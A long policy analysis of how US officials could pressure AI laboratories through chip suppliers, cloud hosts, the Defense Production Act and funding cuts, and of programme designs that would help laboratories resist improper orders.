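A chip designer such as Nvidia develops and sells chips, but another company usually manufactures them. A data centre owner provides the building, power and cooling, and a cloud host runs the machines and rents them out. Google does all of this itself except the manufacturing, whereas Anthropic often depends on a different company at each stage. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* describes one such deal, in which Hut 8 is developing a data centre in Texas, Lambda will rent the computing power to Anthropic, and Nvidia supplies the chips.

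Anthropic gets nothing from that site if any one of the three companies stops. If each had a 10 per cent chance of complying with an improper order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would comply is about 27 per cent. A second site protects Anthropic only if it relies on different companies.

The table shows the main suppliers of five American laboratories. Anthropic's are the best documented, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares. The other rows rest on deals that the companies announced, or that news organisations reported, by early 2026, so they may miss later ones. Some of the chips are still on order, including up to two gigawatts' worth that Anthropic agreed to buy from AMD in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). (The industry measures data centres by the electricity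 they can draw.)

| Laboratory | Chip suppliers | Cloud hosts | Data centre owners | Hosts with clouds for secret work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, AMD, Google, Nvidia | Akamai, Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Lambda, Microsoft, Nscale, SpaceX, Volta Infra | The larger hosts, and developers such as Hut 8 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| OpenAI | Amazon, AMD, Broadcom (OpenAI's own design), Cerebras, Nvidia | Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | The larger hosts, and developers such as Crusoe | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
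| Google | Google, with Broadcom | Google | Google | Google |
| Meta | AMD, Broadcom (Meta's own design), Nvidia | CoreWeave, Google, Meta, Nebius | Meta, partly with the investment firm Blue Owl | Google |
| xAI | Nvidia | Oracle, SpaceX (xAI's parent) | SpaceX | Oracle |

The last column lists the hosts that share a Pentagon cloud contract, signed in December 2022, which covers secret and top-secret work. A listing does not mean the laboratory has put a secret model on that host.

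Anthropic's computing supply is less varied than its long list of hosts suggests. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up the company's recent contracts. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд*, a Russian summary of that article, puts the total at 14.8 gigawatts, of which Google and Amazon will provide about 11, or roughly three-quarters.

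### The fewest suppliers that could stop every laboratory

To stop a laboratory completely, a faction needs every supplier the laboratory can use, so to stop all five laboratories it needs every company in the relevant column. If it only wants to disrupt their work, one important supplier from each row is enough, and the same company may appear in several rows.

The faction would need six companies to cause a complete stop through chips: Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, Google and Nvidia. Disruption would require only Nvidia and either Google or Broadcom, because Nvidia supplies every laboratory in the table except Google, which trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs.

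The faction would need all 13 cloud hosts to stop the laboratories' work completely. To disrupt it, the faction would need four of the hosts that laboratories rely on heavily: Google, Meta, SpaceX and either Microsoft or Oracle. If lighter use also counted, the number would again be only two, because Google hosts at least some work for every laboratory except xAI. But OpenAI and Meta get only a small part of their computing from Google and could probably manage without it.

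Google's and Amazon's own chips make the five laboratories less dependent on Nvidia. Without them, Nvidia alone could disrupt all five, and stopping them completely would take four chip suppliers instead of six. The chips offer less protection against a government, because Google and Amazon are also two of the largest hosts. If Anthropic runs Claude on Google's chips in Google's cloud, a government order to Google would remove both at once. ServerNews reports one partial exception, a $200 billion deal for TPUs that Anthropic can use without Google's direct involvement.

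Nearly all these chips also come from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Broadcom and Cerebras all use it, so at this stage the smallest set is a single company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists dependence on TSMC as a significant risk, mainly because of possible natural disasters, trade restrictions and conflict with China. The US government could send a priority order to TSMC's factory in Arizona but has no such power over its factories in Taiwan.

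Orders to chip companies also take effect slowly, because a laboratory can keep using the chips it already has, and Nvidia says its chips contain no "kill switch". An interruption in supply would hurt most when the laboratory needed a larger cluster for its next model. A cloud host, by contrast, can close an account in minutes.

Developers have fewer hosts to choose from for classified work. Only the four hosts in the Pentagon's contract could readily take over a classified model from one another, and all four have the same customer. In the six-laboratory programme, the agency runs the classified network itself, so laboratory C's model has only one host, which is also the laboratory's funder.

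### How an order to a supplier reaches its customers

The simplest way is to make the supplier stop serving a customer. Even an informal request may be enough. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, about a day after a senator's staff asked Amazon about the site. Amazon said it acted because WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, not because of the inquiry. WikiLeaks quickly found hosts in Europe, but a website is much easier to move than a training run.

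An order to block some customers can also cut off the rest. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra, on an order Anthropic received in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models. He said the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Anthropic was the supplier in that case, but a cloud host given a badly worded order and a short deadline might also cut off a laboratory that the order wasn't meant to affect.

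The government can also use a priority rating to put its own work first. A cloud host with a large rated order would serve the agency while laboratory B waited. The order need not mention B. B might never learn whether the agency needed the machines or wanted to delay B's next model, and it could not easily sue a host that was obeying the law.

Rozenshtein argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. Here it would demand time on ordinary servers, which the host already sells, so the host would find the order hard to challenge.

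Finally, the government can ask suppliers about their customers. A host knows how many chips a laboratory is using and can often tell when a large training run begins. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The government's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act could cover domestic customers too. A judge may also forbid the host to tell the customer about a government request. Microsoft sued the government over these secrecy orders in 2016, saying it had received nearly 2,600 in 18 months. It dropped the case the following year, after the Justice Department agreed to use them more sparingly.

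Hosts have less reason to resist a demand for information than an order to drop a customer, because they lose little by answering. A faction that wanted to know which laboratory had the strongest model might therefore learn more, and learn it sooner, from the hosts than from the laboratories.

### Taking enough computing power to stop everyone else

The government might use these powers to stop private frontier training without banning it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the DPA could let it take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Laboratories could still run smaller models.

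Cost is another obstacle besides the legal doubts, because the government has to pay for what it orders. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. At that rate, one laboratory's computing costs about $18 billion a year, more than half of the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for the whole DPA in 2027. Buying the capacity of all five laboratories would therefore require much more money from Congress. An order that only reserved the capacity might cost much less at first, but the hosts would probably sue for compensation.

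However, the government would not have to take all of a laboratory's machines. Most of Anthropic's computing bill went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. A laboratory that lost half its machines to the government could keep its products running by giving up its next model, and customers might not notice for months.

In a programme with several performers, the agency could use its control over computing to reward some and punish others. Suppose it reserves most of the country's largest clusters and shares them among the six laboratories. Laboratory A, which hardly needs the agency's money, would then need its permission to train models. If A objected to an order, the agency's director could give A's time on the machines to Laboratory D and describe this as a scheduling decision.

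### Anthropic's cloud hosts after the February announcement

Hegseth's post of 27 February 2026, which barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, tested how cloud hosts respond to pressure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the post, read literally, would have stopped them from renting servers to Anthropic, supplying it with chips or selling Claude to their own customers.

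ITPro reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud providers. Without them, the company would have lost almost half of its sales and most of its machines. Few companies could survive that, so its right to refuse the Pentagon's contract would have been of little use.

The large hosts stood by Anthropic. In the first week of March, Microsoft announced that its lawyers had studied the designation and that Claude could stay available to customers other than the Pentagon. Google and Amazon took similar positions, and Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. But by then the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its formal letters, which were much narrower than Hegseth's post. The hosts therefore showed that they would support Anthropic when their lawyers thought it was legal, but this doesn't show that they would have defied an enforceable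 ban.

Smaller companies were more cautious. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that contractors had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They said some of their members had spent weeks working out what the posts meant and whether they had to rebuild products that used Claude. The associations supported Anthropic and had reason to stress the damage, but a small contractor could reasonably decide that keeping one software supplier was not worth the risk.

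The government then gave up most of the ban in Lin's court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on specific Pentagon work, and that contractors could use Claude for everything else. They could use it under a general licence to help write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

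These statements concerned the designation that Lin later struck down. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld reaches further into Pentagon work because, under the regulations that TechNet cites, it can cover anything a contractor uses to perform the contract. The same law allows a stronger measure, a general exclusion or removal order, which can apply to cloud services across all of a department's purchasing. The secretary of war can issue one, but only after consulting a council of agencies and normally giving 30 days' notice. By 8 April, the government had issued no such order against Anthropic.

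Even a general order would control only what the government buys, so it would not let the Pentagon tell Amazon to close Anthropic's commercial account. The greater danger is that officials do not need a formal order if the cloud host fears losing its own government contracts.

### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nine months later, the administration intervened in the management of Nvidia, a supplier on which four of the five laboratories depend. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over an extramarital affair that had raised security concerns. On 17 November, the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back. On 22 November, they voted unanimously to do so, according to the company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

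President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return, and Vice President Vance had lobbied the directors. Afterwards, Trump said the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do", as quoted in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

*The Washington Post* then reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA to pressure the board. A Pentagon official told Newsweek that these conversations "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

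The Defense Production Act gives nobody the power to appoint a chief executive, but the reported plan did not rely on such a power. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* says the government could have made Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits. The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reports that Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubted that the law supported this and thought export controls would work better. It also says it was unclear whether the idea had reached Trump or Vance, and cites a person familiar with the board's thinking who said the board had not seen the talks as a threat.

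The report is therefore weak evidence that officials are ready to use the DPA in this way. Even if it is right, they only discussed doing so. The public part of the episode is better established, since Trump himself took credit for the decision. But the directors also had an ordinary business reason to change their minds. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31 per cent on the day it announced Huang's return. Because the president and the shareholders wanted the same thing, the episode does not show what the board would do if they disagreed.

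The reported threat would also have harmed companies with no part in the dispute. If Nvidia had diverted chips to military projects, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI could not have bought them. A government dispute with one supplier could therefore slow four laboratories at once.

### How much protection several suppliers give

Suppliers have their own reasons to resist government pressure. Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than five times the $9 billion ceiling of the Pentagon's cloud contract, which Amazon shares with three other companies. If officials had made Amazon choose between the two, it would have had a stronger financial reason to choose Anthropic. Cloud hosts also need customers to trust that their machines will stay on,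 and they have the lawyers to fight an order that threatens this trust.

Laboratories are also spreading their risk. Besides the large clouds, Anthropic now has contracts with several smaller hosts, including one with Nscale for a site in West Virginia. If one host fails, a laboratory with spare capacity elsewhere can keep running its models while it looks for more. The additional hosts do less to reduce dependence on Nvidia, because Nscale and Lambda also use its chips.

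However, some suppliers would have little reason to take risks for a laboratory. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models that compete with Claude, and SpaceX owns xAI, which does too. The investor blog inter.capital reports that either side can end SpaceX's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with Anthropic at 90 days' notice. An official might be able to get SpaceX to drop Anthropic just by suggesting it.

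Suppliers also help finance laboratories. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic fails to pay for equipment it leases. Google and AMD also tie some of their funding for Anthropic to leases or to the installation of their equipment. A laboratory that replaced one of these suppliers might therefore have to replace part of its financing too.

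The measure of dependence used for money also applies to computing power. If Google and Amazon provided three-quarters of Anthropic's capacity, and replacing it took two years, losing both would deprive the company of 18 months' worth of computing, a far greater loss than losing the Pentagon's award. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but it can't store computing power for later, and money helps little if no supplier is free to sell.

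Having several hosts protects a laboratory well when officials put informal pressure on one company. The faction has to persuade each host separately, each has its own shareholders and lawyers, and one refusal may keep the laboratory running. Having several hosts protects much less against a lawful order to all of them. An allocation order from the Commerce Department could reach every large American host on the same day, and their boards would have no more right to ignore it than the laboratories would. In the model with a shared cause, having several hosts makes each laboratory less likely to fail on its own but barely changes the chance that the government stops all the laboratories.

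The protection is also uneven. Laboratory A can afford to contract with five hosts and pay for some machines it rarely uses. Laboratory C probably has one host, and if it gets its computing power through the programme, the agency may have chosen that host.

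## Which programme designs would make performers more independent

A third view is that the number of laboratories matters less than the rules they work under. Whether six laboratories act independently might depend on whether a single director can stop paying all of them within a week. A programme's designers could make it harder to threaten every laboratory at once, help each laboratory survive a refusal, or stop a faction from taking a refused request to another laboratory. Most proposals do one or two of these things, and all have drawbacks.

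### Several agencies under one president

Funding a developer through several agencies would give it real protection against a faction inside one of them. If laboratory C got its federal money in equal parts from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, a hostile director at one of them could take away only a third of it. Having several funders would be little help against a faction around the president, who can dismiss the heads of all three agencies. Harvard's many federal funders did not protect it in 2025.

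In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress create commissions whose members a president could dismiss only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. Such a commission could have funded AI laboratories without its members fearing dismissal for disagreeing with the president. President Trump later dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by six votes to three that he could do so and overruled the 1935 decision, which left Congress little room to create such commissions.

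The ruling is final, but its exact reach is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court did not fully define executive power, but it included in that power making binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing on the government's behalf. A body that only paid for research would do none of these, so its lawyers could argue that the ruling doesn't cover it. A judge might well reply that spending public money under a statute is also executing the law.

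The Federal Reserve is an exception, because on the same day the Court kept the protection for its governors. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the Court also found that the administration had not let one governor argue her case before dismissing her. But Congress probably could not just give the AI programme to the Federal Reserve, because the Court warned against giving it regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (quoted by the law firm Jones Day, 2026).

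A private corporation chartered by Congress may be a better option. The Court mentioned Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts as chartered bodies that nobody thinks wield executive power. Such a corporation could fund the laboratories as long as Congress kept funding it.

### Whether Congress holds a separate purse

Federal money comes from Congress, which the president cannot dismiss. If the president must spend the money Congress appropriates, a faction at the White House cannot cut off the laboratories' funding without also winning over a majority in both chambers.

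The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 was meant to secure this, after President Nixon refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel spending sends Congress a message and may freeze the money for 45 days of continuous session. If Congress does not pass a bill agreeing to the cut in that time, the president must release the money. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains how a president can avoid this requirement through a "pocket rescission". Most appropriations expire at the end of the financial year, on 30 September. If the president sends the message fewer than 45 days before then, the money can expire while it is frozen, and the spending is cut without Congress's agreement.

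Trump used a pocket rescission in August 2025 to withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first in nearly 50 years. A district judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but the Supreme Court let the freeze continue. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, the Court thought the aid groups probably could not sue to force the spending, and did not decide whether the tactic was legal. The justices also gave heavy weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, so the case is a weaker precedent for domestic programmes.

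The second came on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until November. It covered about $810 million in 11 accounts, mostly for domestic programmes. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports that within days the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, called the withholding illegal. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* adds that officials had already been withholding the money for months, and that no court has upheld the tactic on its merits. A lawsuit was under way by early October.

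Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* defends the tactic on the grounds that Congress chooses when its money expires and could have chosen a later date. That is a weak reason to think Congress wanted the money to go unspent, but it suggests that a programme could be protected by appropriations with no expiry date, which a president cannot withhold until they lapse. Another remedy is a bill by Representative Brendan Boyle that would make the budget office release money at least 90 days before it expires.

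Neither remedy is much use if nobody can enforce it. The 1974 Act lets the head of the audit body sue, but the Cato Institute points out that the administration faced no consequences in 2025. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) observes that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review. The programme's founding statute would therefore have to say that a laboratory can sue for money Congress has appropriated to it.

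Congress must also be willing to use its power. Leading Republicans refused to restore the foreign aid or to ban late requests, although their party's senior Senate appropriator, Susan Collins, called the 2026 withholding illegal. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Legal 500 reports that they have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracting. Congress may then act much more like a second funder, but a laboratory cannot plan a five-year research programme on that basis, because control of Congress could change at the next election.

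### Money voted early and money already paid

Another approach is to commit money for several years and let the agency stop it only for fraud or failure to do the work. The closest test of this is public broadcasting. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 as a private non-profit that passed federal money to radio and television stations. From the mid-1970s, Congress usually approved the money two years ahead, so that politicians who disliked a broadcast could not retaliate in the next budget.

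The arrangement lasted about half a century. In April 2025, Trump tried to dismiss three of the corporation's five directors, who stayed on while the dispute went to court. In July, Congress passed his request to cancel about $9 billion of spending, including some $1.1 billion for the corporation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) notes that no president had got such a bill through since 1992. The Senate passed the 2025 bill by 51 to 48 and the House by 216 to 213. A spending bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, but a bill cancelling the same money under the 1974 Act does not.

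The cancelled money included funding for the year that began on 1 October, so the corporation had about ten weeks' notice instead of the two years of security it had been promised. It announced its closure on 1 August, and its board voted to dissolve it the following January. Broadcasters fared much as one would expect from the earlier measure of dependence. National Public Radio, which got about 1 per cent of its income directly from the corporation, kept broadcasting, while some small rural stations had relied on the corporation for more than half of their income.

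An elected president and an elected Congress followed the law, so this was not capture. But the case shows that they can still cancel money voted in advance if they agree, and that cancelling it takes a smaller majority than approving it usually does.

Paying performers early protects their independence better than promising them money early, but only somewhat. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency placed $20 billion in accounts at Citibank for eight groups that would lend it to clean energy projects. Under President Trump, the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, froze the accounts in early 2025 and cancelled the grants, alleging mismanagement and possible fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong* (2026), a judge asked for evidence of fraud and the agency produced none.

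In August 2026, six of the ten judges on the full D.C. Circuit thought that cancelling the grants over a policy disagreement had probably been unlawful, while the other four relied on Congress's 2025 repeal of the programme, *Trump's EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) reports. The groups still could not draw the money, which they agreed to leave frozen during the appeal, *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports. By 19 November the administration was asking the Supreme Court to let it cancel $16 billion of the grants, according to *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* (Associated Press, 2026). Laboratory C, with six months' income in the bank, would have closed long before then.

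So a clause that allows termination only for cause gives little protection if the agency can allege a cause, stop paying and argue later. Someone outside the agency would have to judge the evidence before the payments stopped. A notice period might help C more than a legal standard would. C needs 18 months to find other backers. If the agency had to keep paying for 12 of them, C would lose nine-tenths of its income for only six months. That is a loss of about 5.4 months' income, which its savings would just cover.

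Having to give laboratories a year's notice would hurt the research, because the agency needs to be able to drop approaches that fail. If it dropped one of six equally funded laboratories, it would still spend a sixth of its annual budget on work it no longer wanted.

Automatic funding has a different weakness if an official has to request it, because the official can decline. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, but its director has to ask for it. Russell Vought, the acting director, who also ran the White House budget office, declined to ask, relying on a legal opinion that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to share. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* describes three rulings against that theory. The latest, on 25 September 2026, also found a breach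 of the constitutional separation of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). A better-drafted law would provide the money without requiring a request.

### Money from outside the federal government

Money from states, allied governments or private customers makes a laboratory more independent than the same sum from another federal agency would, because the president does not directly control those funders.

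US states have too little money to support a large AI laboratory. Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities, started in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money. That would have paid Anthropic's computing bill for about eight days at its rate in the first half of 2026. Allied governments could pay more, but a laboratory that took much of their money might break the rule against excessive foreign influence and lose its facility clearance. An ally may also be reluctant to support a laboratory that Washington wants to punish.

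Private customers are the most promising source of other income. An agency could cap the share of any performer's income that it supplies. If the cap were a third, C's six months of savings could replace the agency's money for the 18 months C needs to find other funding. But the agency may be paying C for work nobody else will buy, such as basic safety research or tools for a classified network. A strict cap would exclude the small laboratories that a distributed programme is supposed to support, leaving it with companies like A and B.

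### Dividing the agency's powers

Congress could put separate bodies in charge of the programme's money, secrecy, classified network and priority orders, so that a director who wanted to punish laboratory B would need help from other officials. This would cause delays and occasional disputes over who is in charge.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for a single national project. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of models' permissions. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. She published this nine months before the *Slaughter* ruling. A board with that much authority would probably now count as exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss its members.

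Any division of power inside the executive branch has this limit. Even H.R. 7688, which would restrict priority orders to declared emergencies, would still let the president declare most of those emergencies.

Even if Congress cannot protect the people who run a body from dismissal, it can still set rules for how the body makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party. How much this helps depends on what happens if the board does nothing. If a laboratory's payments stop unless the board votes to renew them, a president can cut it off by dismissing enough members to prevent a vote. Those dismissals would instead prevent the board from cutting it off if payments continued by default. The president could still appoint obedient replacements, but the Senate would normally have to confirm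 them.

### Exposing the orders

Congress could require the agency to publish every directive it sends to more than one performer, or to file it with the intelligence committees if it is secret. Lawyers at laboratory B could then read the published directives sent to laboratory E, and an official who wanted all six laboratories to delete their records would have to make the request in a document that the public or the committees could read.

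One recent precedent is a requirement from Congress, in force since 2022, that the White House budget office post online its binding instructions on when agencies may spend their money. The office took the website down in March 2025, saying it revealed sensitive deliberations. A judge ruled in July that this was illegal, and the site returned in August. The duty to publish survived, but the office did not meet it for almost five months, at a time when many people wanted to know which money the administration was holding back.

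Since 1959, American intelligence agencies have used a system called CRITIC to send their most urgent messages to the president and other senior officials simultaneously. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt it to report dangerous abilities in AI models, but laboratories could also use a similar channel to tell Congress about improper orders. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a CRITIC message but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. In an AI programme, the agency that gave the order should not control whether the laboratory's report is sent.

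The *Slaughter* ruling leaves Congress more freedom here. The Court repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and gathering information, and said that gathering information may merely help Congress legislate. Congress could therefore keep the register of directives in its own audit body, whose head does not answer to the president.

Publishing an order does not stop it from taking effect. Hegseth's memorandum on "any lawful use" was public, and it still governed new contracts. Publication helps only if judges, voters or members of Congress respond. It also creates a security risk, because foreign intelligence services would want a list of what the government asks its AI laboratories to do. Filing the list in secret reduces that risk, but leaves the laboratories relying on committees that have sometimes been slow to object.

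### A right to confer and a right to refuse

A right to confer would require at least two changes. Each laboratory would need a lawyer with clearance to discuss the programme's secret requests with lawyers at the other five, and Congress would have to exempt those discussions from antitrust law. Officials could not insist on attending, although they do under the Defense Production Act. The exemption should exclude prices, because laboratories meeting in private could agree to charge the government more. The laboratories might also persuade one another to give in to the government's requests.

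A right to refuse would go further. The agreement could list a few kinds of request that a laboratory may decline, such as deleting records of use, training a hidden loyalty into a model or using a model against domestic political opponents. For an agreed period after a refusal, the agency could not respond by ending the laboratory's funding, withdrawing its clearance or designating it a supply chain risk. This would protect conduct as well as speech, whereas the constitutional limits on funding conditions mostly protect only speech.

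American law already has a similar right to refuse. In 1973, Congress provided that taking certain federal health money does not oblige a hospital to perform abortions or sterilisations against its religious beliefs or moral convictions. Later provisions protect individual staff. The right has lasted for more than 50 years under presidents who strongly disagreed about abortion. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse who said her hospital had forced her to assist in an abortion could not sue under the law. That left enforcement to the health department, which also pays the grants. A right to refuse would give a laboratory little protection if the laboratory had to rely on its funding agency to enforce it.

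### Computers that keep running

The programme could pay for each laboratory to keep working copies of its model with two cloud hosts that use different chips, and to own enough machines to run the model for a few months. It could also bar the agency from choosing the hosts. These measures would protect C from a frightened supplier. They would protect it from an allocation order to every large host only if C owned machines that the order did not cover.

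Owning enough computing hardware to train a new frontier model would cost billions of dollars, so a small laboratory could realistically protect only the model it already had. Each extra copy of a model also increases the risk of theft.

### The objection that laboratories would veto an elected government

Critics of these designs can quote the *Slaughter* opinion, which is largely an argument against dividing executive power. According to the opinion, the framers of the Constitution feared that several executives would act slowly, leak secrets and hide their mistakes behind one another. The Court repeated a line from an earlier case, "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". If one president is in charge, voters know whom to dismiss when things go wrong, but they have no power to dismiss laboratory B's board.

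The objection is strongest when the order is lawful and the laboratory is acting out of self-interest. A new president might want to stop work on surveillance tools that her predecessor had commissioned, and a laboratory that profits from them could call its resistance a matter of principle. It would be hard to write a rule that protects only principled refusals. Delay could also be dangerous. If foreign hackers were shutting down power stations, the agency might need a modified model within hours, too soon for six boards to consult their lawyers first. The Court also warned that officials free of the president's control often end up serving Congress instead, so a faction might form around a powerful committee chairman.

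Defenders reply that declining work is not a veto, because the government can ask someone else, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms. This is a good answer where there are several capable laboratories. But no programme design removes the underlying conflict, because a refusal protects the public most when no other laboratory could do the work, which is also when it is closest to a veto.

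A compromise would let the president override a refusal, but only in a signed order that goes to Congress the same day. The government would keep final authority, and voters would know who was responsible. A faction lower in the government that had been using the president's authority without his knowledge would have to stop or reveal itself. A president who led the faction could still sign the order, but he could not hide it from Congress. In a real emergency, the override could take effect immediately and be reviewed afterward.

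Defenders can also point out that Congress is elected. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on more than a century in which Congress set up agencies with some independence from the president. If Congress enacted a right to refuse, a laboratory that used it would be following the law. But supporters would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to enact such a law.

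### What the designs would change for the six laboratories

The table sorts the designs by their likely effect on the shared threat (*c* in the earlier formulas), on each laboratory's own chance of giving way (*s*) and on substitution. The sorting is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Design | Threat to all six | Each laboratory's own chance of giving way | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
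| Several federal agencies | Lower, unless the faction is around the president | Slightly lower for C and D | No effect |
| Customers and other non-federal money | Lower | Much lower for C and D | No effect |
| A year's notice, with payments continuing | Lower | Lower for C and D | No effect |
| Separate bodies for money, secrecy and priority orders | Lower, unless the faction is around the president | Little change | No effect |
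| Publishing or reporting directives | Lower if Congress or the courts respond | Lower | Somewhat harder |
| Right to confer | Uncertain | Probably lower | Somewhat harder |
| Right to refuse | Lower | Lower | No effect |
| Several hosts and some owned machines | Lower, except against an order to all hosts | Lower | No effect |

Suppose that several of these together halved the shared threat from 10 per cent to 5, and reduced each laboratory's own chance of giving way from 30 per cent to 20. The chance of success would fall from about 10 per cent to 5 for a faction that needed all six laboratories, but only from 89 per cent to about 75 for a faction that needed just one. That is a poor return for so much law and money, and 75 per cent is still about twice the 37 per cent for a single laboratory without any of these protections.

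Substitution becomes harder only if one laboratory's refusal limits what the agency can do with the others. If the first refusal of a listed request automatically suspended that request across the programme, the faction would get only one attempt. With the improved figures, its chance of success would be about 24 per cent, though higher in practice because the faction would start with the laboratory that looked weakest.

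Under a stronger version, the classified network would accept a change to a model only if two laboratories had approved it with their own cryptographic keys: the one that made the model and a second that the agency did not choose. If either laboratory's refusal were enough to block the change, the faction's chance would fall to about 9 per cent. The second laboratory would have to inspect a competitor's work, which the competitor would dislike, and every urgent repair would take longer. Since the agency runs the machines, its engineers could still remove the cryptographic check, but that would take time and more people would know.

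Even this binds only the six companies in the programme, so the agency or another department could take the request to a company outside it.
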